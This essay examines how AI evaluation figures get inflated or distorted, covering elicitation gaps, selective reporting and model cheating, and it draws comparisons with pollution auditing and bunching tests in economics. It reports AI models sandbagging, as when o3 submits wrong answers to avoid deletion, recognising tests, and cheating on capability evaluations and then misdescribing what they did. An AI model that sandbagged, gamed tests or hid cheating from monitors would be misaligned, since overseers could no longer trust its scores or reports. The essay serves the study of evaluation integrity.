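Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, collected cases in which a second tester or a second calculation gave a much higher score. One involved RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. On some of these tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51, so the two testers' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

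Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he accepts there could have been a good reason. Differences in time limits or computing power might explain some of the gap. But a reader who saw only Anthropic's two scores wouldn't have known that the older model could do more than twice as well.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, counting one attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, with no change in the model's capability. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed a single attempt on such tasks at the time, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but published no results.

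Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked. They establish that a gap can be very large, but they aren't evidence of how large it usually is.

The 2025 scores are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published test records, gives the newer Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 97% when each run is scored as a pass or a fail. The 2025 scores used a different scale, but better elicitation can add little when a model succeeds nearly every time, so the problem now arises on harder tests.

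Developers now disclose some weaknesses in their elicitation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic said in that model's system card that one sabotage test was under-elicited, enough to reduce its confidence in the result. The company also checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers a trial in which teams used the model on difficult biology problems. As quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card acknowledges that the teams had significant operational problems, which came from the product and its tools and not necessarily from the model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the scores might have been higher if the tools had worked better. Readers can infer the likely direction of the error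 from a disclosure like this, but not its size.

### The best of ten variants

A developer often finishes training with several versions of a model and has to choose one. If it chooses by test score, the version it picks will tend to be both better than the others and luckier on the test.

Every test score includes some chance, because a different set of questions or a repeat run would give a slightly different result. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally good, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Any one version's score will on average match the true value, but the best of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, above it. This excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.6 standard deviations for two to 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

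If the versions differ in true ability, part of the gain is real. If true ability also varies between versions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the best of ten is about 4.4 points above the average. Half of this gain comes from choosing a better model, which benefits customers. The other half is luck and disappears when someone tests the model again.

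The bonus from luck also shrinks when the versions are alike, because they tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the bonus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of chance and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in one of the tests that way. With ten versions, the bonus would be about 1.1 standard deviations in the first case and 0.4 in the second. In their main examples, choosing among 27 related versions requires the same correction as choosing among 5 to 19 independent ones.

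Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried or how similar they were. Yang and Chen therefore suggest asking how many hidden versions it would take to make a claim unconvincing. They applied this to 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. Of the three larger gaps, one stopped being convincing with three hidden versions. A claim from a later edition of the ranking remained convincing under every correction they showed. Selection is therefore a serious problem for some claims, but most were already unconvincing because of statistical noise.

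The same arithmetic applies to safety figures. If ten versions of a model each had a true failure rate of 50% on a 1,000-question test, conditions close to those of xAI's honesty test, the best-scoring one would fail about 47.6% of the questions, assuming the chance variation in their scores was independent.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

The best evidence on selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site combines the votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins roughly 64% of the votes between them.

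*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena under false names and published a score only for the version they released. The researchers counted 27 versions from Meta in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They saw none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models were also ranked.

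They also submitted their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That's true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from this kind of error. The published margins imply a standard error of about 11 points, so luck alone would add an average of 6 points for the best of two identical copies, 17 for the best of ten and 22 for the best of 27.

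Arena objected more convincingly to the paper's largest figure. Singh and colleagues wrote that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere they gave about 50 points for 20 versions. Both figures came from a simulation, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

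The two sides disagree less than it seems. If the identical copies had about 1,000 votes each, raising that to 3,000 would cut the standard error from 11 points to about 6, and the best of 50 copies would gain about 14 points, which is near Arena's estimate. A 14-point lead means winning about 52% of votes. That hardly matters to a user, but it can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

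Arena also said that the bonus disappears as new users vote. New votes do dilute it, and if a model with 3,000 votes from private testing gets 3,000 more, about half of the bonus is left. But new votes don't remove the advantage of a version that suits the ranking's voters without being better in general. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, training a model on more data from the site raised its success rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. That is possible, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt that a higher rank always means a better model.

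Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use private testing, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score and limit how many versions each developer could test at a time, for example to three, but it did neither. By September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, had rules that openly allowed developers to test several versions in private, and it marked a score as preliminary until the released model had collected enough new votes.

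The rules Arena published in April 2026 keep both provisions. They also let a developer publish a score up to two weeks before a model's general release, but only if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Readers still don't learn how many versions a developer tried.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A developer can also choose a measure that its model does well on. For example, a model can reach a 100% refusal rate on harmful requests by refusing everything, which is why the Chinese rules also limit refusals of harmless questions.

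Combining the two rates into one score would bring the problem back. If a test has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, a model that refuses everything responds correctly to 90% of them. With equal numbers of each, the same model would score 50%, so whoever sets the mix decides how much excessive refusal lowers the score.

*Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations Anthropic published in November 2026, points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests someone built. A refusal test counts it as a success when a model declines to talk to someone with suicidal thoughts who asks for help. Anthropic argues that a refusal can itself do harm, and Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and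 cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding the details that would make an attack possible.

A refusal rate also depends on how the tester detects refusals. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a program that looks for fixed patterns in a model's answers, and warns that the resulting rates don't establish whether those answers are safe or helpful. For example, a model could apologise and decline, then give half of the requested instructions.

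Most refusal tests use single questions, but people who want harmful information often approach it gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who is preparing a romance scam but claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent by itself. Anthropic recommends testing with simulated conversations and failing the model if it responds badly at any point.

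Longer conversations lower scores even without clever manipulation. If a model responds badly to 1% of messages at random, it will fail nearly 10% of ten-message conversations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in an online edition by hugobowne, reports that the model gave a harmless answer to difficult single questions about 99% of the time, much like earlier models. But in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, it responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that published only the single-question figure would have hidden a serious weakness in the older model. The two tests differ in more than length, because an answer can be harmless without being appropriate. In the other nine subjects, the models performed about as well as each other in long conversations too.

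Anthropic's recommendations would make safety figures more meaningful but harder to check. Anyone can count refusals, but deciding whether an answer was appropriate takes judgement, and developers increasingly leave that to another AI model. Such a judge may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information, and it may favour models from its own company. Anthropic advises developers to check AI judges against human experts, decide what to measure before they test, and report the uncertainty in the results. Deciding what to measure beforehand is probably the most useful of these against gaming, because it's much harder to pick a flattering measure before seeing the scores.

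### Models that recognise a test

Developers make all the choices described so far, but a model can also affect its own score. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than elsewhere, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to hide a skill.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. It worked out the correct answers but submitted wrong ones. The situation was artificial, and one case can't show how often this happens. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in a similar test. It planned some wrong answers, then decided that the real purpose was probably to test its honesty and submitted correct ones, so recognising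 the test made its score more accurate.

Kovařík and colleagues use a calculation to show why it matters whether a model can recognise tests. In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new coding assistant has a fault that makes it deliberately write insecure code in 1% of tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. If a faulty assistant behaves the same in tests as in real use, its chance of passing them all is only about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so the company can be almost certain that its assistant is safe. But if a faulty assistant can recognise every test and behaves well in all of them, it is certain to pass, so the chance of a fault is still 50% after the tests.

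Passing tests is also much weaker evidence when an assistant recognises only some of them. According to O'Brien, British government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time. If the faulty assistant recognised 80% of the tests and behaved well in those, only 200 tests would still be informative. It would have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of passing them all, so after a clean result there would still be a 12% chance that the company's assistant has the fault. The company would have to run 5,000 tests to regain its original confidence.

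There is no evidence that Opus 4.6 used its awareness in this way. However, the model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests slightly less often, 72% of the time, but said so in 11% of interactions. A tester who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

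Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising and suggests that the models' reasoning about the test's purpose partly explains it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

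### Cheating on tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task or against its rules. It uses the word without assuming the model meant to deceive anyone. A model that cheats successfully gets credit for a skill it may not have, so cheating normally raises a capability figure, whereas sandbagging lowers it.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that five models all tried to cheat in tests of hacking skill without being prompted to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs of each model.

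| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor that may have missed some. They also include failed attempts, which don't raise a score. Chance could explain the differences between neighbouring models in the table but probably not the gap between the top and bottom models, although runs on the same tasks aren't fully independent.

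Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and when they acknowledged what they had done, they often said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of this may have been genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, since it often didn't mention the cheating.

AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published results. A developer close to a release date may not have time to do this. If a model solves 40% of the tasks honestly and another 8% by cheating, a tester who doesn't read the transcripts will report 48%.

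When a model cheats on a test of a dangerous skill, the inflated score at least makes it look more dangerous than it is. Cheating is more worrying when the developer wants a high score, as on a test of the model's usefulness for safety research, or when customers take the score as a promise of how well the model works without cheating.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says there are more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

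This method failed in June 2026, when METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
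| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds twice and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other five runs. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above the 50% threshold that defines the time horizon.

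All three ways of handling cheating have a problem. Counting it as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does the work as asked, but it understates ability if the model could have solved the task honestly and cheated because it was easier. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

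METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but after the outside test failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI, the developer, had supplied.

### Who answers for the figure

A developer that allows a model one attempt, picks one version out of ten or reports only refusals should be able to explain that choice, whether or not it meant to improve the score. The organiser of a public ranking shares responsibility because it decides which results the developer may keep private.

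It's less clear who should be held responsible when the model itself cheats. Engineers wrote the software that let Volkswagen's cars recognise a test. There's no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to spoil METR's measurement, but OpenAI did train the model. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and concluded that training techniques probably matter a lot. If so, developers can influence how often their models cheat and should be held responsible for it.

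Whoever runs the test is responsible for checking for cheating and reporting how it affected the score. METR believes that the instructions and exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, so the tester may also be part of the cause. A developer that sends a regulator an inflated score without checking for cheating may not have intended to mislead, but the EU's fines also cover negligence, and since AISI's study it would be hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

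Responsibility for sandbagging is harder to assign. Anthropic's risk report notes that people could instruct a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the model might do so by itself. The scores could look identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the instructions the model received and probably its training records, both of which the developer holds.

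Holding developers responsible for their models' cheating would also give them a reason to lower the measured cheating rate. They could do this by training models to follow the rules, or by penalising visible signs of cheating until the models cheat in ways that monitors miss. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and praised OpenAI for not training the model to keep it out of its written reasoning. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might only be better at avoiding detection.

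## Finding a shifted figure and measuring independently

METR could read what GPT-5.6 Sol did in each run, but most oversight bodies see only the reported numbers. Those numbers alone sometimes reveal a problem, because institutions that adjust their figures to meet a threshold leave too many results on one side of it. Somebody usually has to measure again to learn the true level.

### Counting on either side of a limit

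Suppose many factories must keep the dust in their smoke at or below 150 units. The table shows, with invented numbers, how many report a reading in each band near the limit.

| Reported reading | Everyone is honest | Some factories just over the limit report less | Every factory subtracts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121–130 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 131–140 | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| 141–150 | 92 | 132 | 88 |
| 151–160 | 88 | 48 | 84 |
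| 161–170 | 84 | 84 | 80 |
| 171–180 | 80 | 80 | 76 |

The counts decline gradually when every factory reports honestly, with no break at the limit of 150. If 40 factories move their readings from just above the limit to just below it, the counts show an excess just below 150 and an equal shortfall just above it.

The simplest check is a binomial test. A researcher takes the reports closest to the limit and works out how often tossing a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. The two middle bands hold 180 reports in both cases, so an even split would put 90 on each side, with a standard deviation of √180/2, or about 6.7. The honest factories have 92 reports below the limit, which is within one standard deviation of 90. The count of 132 in the other case is more than six standard deviations above 90, and would occur by chance far less than once in a million tries.

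But honest counts don't have to be equal on both sides of the limit, because the number of reports per band may rise or fall across it even without gaming. With ten times as many factories and three bands on each side, the honest column would give 2,880 reports below the limit and 2,520 above it, and the binomial test would raise a false alarm. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a wider window increases this error, while a narrower one leaves fewer reports to compare.

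The density test, which Justin McCrary introduced in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, allows for the slope of the distribution. The researcher fits a curve to the reports on each side of the limit and compares the two curves' heights at the limit. To estimate how many reports have moved, economists fit one curve to the counts further from the limit and measure the surplus above that curve near the limit. They first developed this method to study taxes, according to Kleven's *Bunching* (2016).

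These methods all assume that honest data would be fairly smooth. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a smooth curve can be steep enough to look like a jump.

McCrary tried his test on the US House of Representatives. He found no jump in the results of popular elections, where no candidate can control the margin precisely, but found one in the House's own roll-call votes. This can happen without any miscounting, because party leaders can often count their supporters before a vote and have little reason to hold one they expect to lose narrowly. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) gives another example of data with no clear jump, from a blood count with a cut-off of 350 for HIV treatment. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as the one near that cut-off about one time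 in five.

Researchers can learn more by checking whether a jump at a threshold is larger where the motive is stronger. Tokdar and colleagues studied shareholder votes on proposals from company managers and found that managers win suspiciously many close votes. This jump at the majority line was larger when an influential adviser to shareholders opposed the managers, and smaller when many financial analysts followed the company. The pattern is hard to explain by chance, but it doesn't show how the managers got their narrow wins.

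### Digit tests

Invented numbers can also have unusual digits. In many large collections of figures, such as invoice amounts that range from a few pounds to many thousands, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that start with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits more evenly.

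Cerqueti and Ventura (2026) note in *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* that American courts have admitted evidence based on Benford's law in criminal cases. They also warn that the law often fails for small data sets and for figures with a fixed range. For example, if hospital stays all lasted between 200 and 399 minutes, even honest records would all start with 2 or 3. The last digit is more useful for such data, as with the excess of New Zealand emergency stays recorded at exactly six hours. A forger who knows Benford's law can also invent numbers that follow it.

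### What these tests miss

Subtracting 10 from every reading, as in the last column of the factory table, moves 88 factories to the passing side, more than twice as many as in the column with the obvious bulge. The last column still looks as smooth as the first, and a density test can't detect this kind of inflation. The test also misses gaming where there is no threshold, and a factory that changes its reading from 300 to 90, rather than to 149, has little effect on the density near the limit.

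A bulge in a density test is not proof of fraud, because the test can't distinguish false dates from real last-minute effort, such as US judges' rush to finish work before the six-month count.

The tests also need many reports. If 60% of the reports near a limit fall on the passing side instead of the expected 50%, a researcher needs about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of noticing. AI developers publish far fewer. xAI reported four dishonesty scores just below its limit. If each had been equally likely to fall on either side, all four would have passed by chance one time in 16.

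A clean result may therefore mean only that there was too little data. With 30 reports just below a limit and 24 just above it, a binomial test finds nothing unusual, but the numbers are also consistent with a true excess of 50%. In *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 publications and couldn't rule out a 50% jump in more than 44% of the tests. He recommends that researchers try to show that any jump is small, which is harder than failing to find one.

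### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who therefore had a reason to report what the plant wanted. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors probably never took some of the readings they reported.

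In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit from a private firm. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditor and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's fee also depended on how well the readings matched these back-checks.

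The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers back-checked some of those plants too, without telling the auditors in advance. For one pollutant, particles in boiler smoke, the table shows the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
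| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

The 73% alone wouldn't have proved that auditors were lying, because plants might have saved money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or the government might have set the limit at a level they could only just meet. In either case, the back-checks would also have bunched below the limit, and they didn't. Under the old system, 59% of the back-checks were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The back-checks also found more very clean plants, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

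Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors booked their visits in advance, so some of the 29% may reflect plants running their filters harder on the day of the visit instead of false reporting. But plants under the new system had the same notice, so this can't explain why the share fell so much.

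Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that the rules changed the firms' behaviour, since the improvement can't have come just from hiring more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, mainly because of less water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. They think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

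A ministry that looked only at the usual figure, the share of audit readings within the limit, would have misjudged the reform. That share was 15 percentage points lower under the new system because auditors had become more honest. Even the true share hardly improved, because pollution fell almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if an audit was accurate, since the regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power unless its pollution was far above the limit.

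Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered. But higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have taken the extra money and kept reporting what the client wanted. Back-checks would also have been a weaker deterrent if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

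### Automated monitors in China

Chinese cities used to have a strong reason to report clean air. From 2003, a city could qualify for a national award only if at least 80% of the days in the year were "blue sky days", with an air pollution index of 100 or less. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined reports from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious jump at the cut-off of 100 in about half of the cities. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution*, estimated that manipulation produced between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue sky days, depending on the year.

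China later automated its air monitoring, which left local officials less opportunity to alter the readings. Cities made the switch on different days. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used these dates in 654 before-and-after comparisons. Weather and season affect air quality, but there's no reason for it to worsen suddenly on the day a city automates its monitors, so a jump in reported pollution that day should come from the reporting.

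Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to about 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The American Economic Association reports an average increase across cities of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, with a positive estimate in more than 70% of cities. The estimate was statistically significant in 33 of them, so the evidence is much stronger for the country as a whole than for any particular city.

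New equipment might also give higher readings for technical reasons. If that were the whole explanation, readings should have risen by similar amounts wherever cities installed the same equipment, so it would help to know how much more they rose where local officials had stronger reasons to cheat. The earlier bunching at 100 already makes manipulation quite plausible.

The bunching studies could detect only readings that officials moved across the blue-sky line. The switch to automated monitors could also reveal under-reporting on very dirty days, when officials could not have believably lowered the index to 100. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, so the old figures had probably led people to protect themselves too little.

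### Other ways to make gaming harder

An oversight body that can't afford new monitors or auditors can still change how it uses the figures it already gets, for example by keeping the timing of a count or an inspection secret. BIV, a Canadian business news outlet, describes a study of 189 Chinese cities whose air was 4.8% cleaner than usual during their annual political meetings and 8.2% dirtier in the five days after. The cities knew the dates, so they could clean up briefly and catch up on production afterwards. Measuring on a random date would have given a better idea of normal conditions.

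The same change would help with a judge who lets two motions a month become overdue and clears them all just before each half-yearly count. A count at a randomly chosen month-end would show five on average instead of zero. Any single count could fall anywhere between zero and ten, though, so the courts would need several to compare judges fairly. They might also lose some of the extra speed, since judges hurry partly because they know the deadline.

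Another option is to judge an institution by several indicators. This works best when the trick that improves one indicator worsens another, as with China's paired limits on refusing harmful and harmless questions. Adding indicators without such a link helps much less. Chinese courts gamed individual indicators even when there were 31 of them, and an institution that is good at gaming one indicator can probably game the next. Every indicator also takes staff time to collect, and if the oversight body combines them into one score, managers will look for the one that is easiest to change.

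Publishing an average instead of a list of offenders removes the threshold, so nobody gains by rushing a case that is about to become overdue. But an average can hide a few very long delays. If a judge takes 100 days over each of 99 motions and 1,000 days over the last one, trimming ten days from each ordinary motion lowers the average by 9.9 days, while deciding the neglected one 900 days sooner lowers it by only 9. The oversight body could also publish the longest waits, without attaching a penalty to any particular number of days. An average without case names would also be harder for outsiders to check.

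The regulator in Gujarat already punished large violations more often than small ones. Plants at less than one and a half times the limit received a closure notice or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for plants at over ten times the limit. The heaviest polluters then cut their emissions most. This fits the idea that penalties that rise with the size of the violation direct effort to the worst cases, but the experiment didn't compare different penalty scales.

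An oversight body can also attach no consequences to some measures. The surveys of English emergency patients were useful for this reason. The extra back-checks at Gujarat plants under the old system were useful too, because the researchers didn't share the results with the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

If a measure is meant to have no consequences, somebody will know about bad performance and have agreed not to act on it. That may be acceptable for a research sample, but it's much harder to defend if the measure reveals a dangerous hospital. Hamblin and Shuker think that giving the public information about the quality of its health services is close to a moral duty. And once newspapers rank hospitals by the measure, it has consequences whatever the ministry intended. A survey of a random sample that doesn't identify individual hospitals avoids most of these problems, but it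 can only estimate how far off the official figures are overall.

### Checking costs money and can fail

Hamblin and Shuker object that collecting data is expensive, and collecting more data to check it is even more expensive. They also worry about a spiral of mistrust. A government that discovers gaming usually asks for more detailed reports, which staff see as a burden imposed by people who don't understand their work. Staff then do whatever satisfies the new requirement with the least effort.

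In Gujarat, the benefits probably exceeded the costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at about $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and new pollution equipment, and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, and the costs exclude the expense of running the equipment. But the benefits would still be larger if the true costs were five times as high.

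Random checks help keep the cost down. An auditor who invents the readings at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. That risk deters auditors who have many clients and something to lose. Random checks are less effective against an institution that files one report a year, because it will escape them four times out of five. To make cheating unprofitable, the penalty would have to be at least five times what the institution gains from a false report, even if every check detected the cheating.

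Independent checks can also be gamed. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year experiment was unlikely to reveal. Automated monitors remove one opportunity to alter a number, but someone still has to keep them running. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* studies strategic shutdowns of pollution monitors. An oversight body should therefore treat missing readings as a warning sign, especially if they are more common on days when pollution is likely to be high.

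A regulator with a limited budget can reasonably use the cheap statistical tests to choose some of the institutions to inspect and pick the rest at random. If inspectors visited only those with suspicious bunching, an institution could avoid inspection by inflating all its figures evenly. Inspectors also shouldn't depend on the institutions they inspect for their next contract, and the same applies to external evaluators of AI models.

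## Outside checks on AI developers' figures

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once plants stopped choosing and paying them. AI developers still decide who may check their figures and how much the checkers see. Some of the best public evidence on how this arrangement works comes from METR's repeated reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

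### Reading, rerunning and testing

An external evaluator can review the developer's argument, rerun the developer's tests, or run new tests on the model. Each of these checks needs different access and catches different kinds of gaming.

| Check | Access needed | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the argument | The full report, the evidence behind it, and staff to question | Overconfident conclusions, badly worded surveys, missing answers | Wrong scores, and faults the developer doesn't know about |
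| Rerun the tests | The same model, questions, tools and scoring rules | Invented scores, lucky runs, mistakes in the settings | A weak test, which gives the same weak result again |
| Run new tests | The model itself, good tools and enough time | Poor elicitation, training aimed at a known test | Skills the evaluator also fails to draw out, and good behaviour by a model that recognises tests |

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks with better tools, but its developer tests it with basic ones and reports 40%. Rerunning the same test would confirm the 40%. A reviewer might ask why the developer used basic tools, but only a new test with better tools would reveal that the model can solve 60%.

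New tests are often short. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said it wasn't trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

An evaluator can also test a developer's safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses that a refusal rate or a written argument would not have revealed.

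### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own against people's wishes, for example by sabotaging safety research. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous skill.

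The checklist led to an important correction. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that it had done this only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake in the company's favour, much like xAI's English-only refusal test, and it might have gone uncorrected if nobody had asked.

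METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew about a problem and would mention it, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and 15 such interviews would have a 79% chance.

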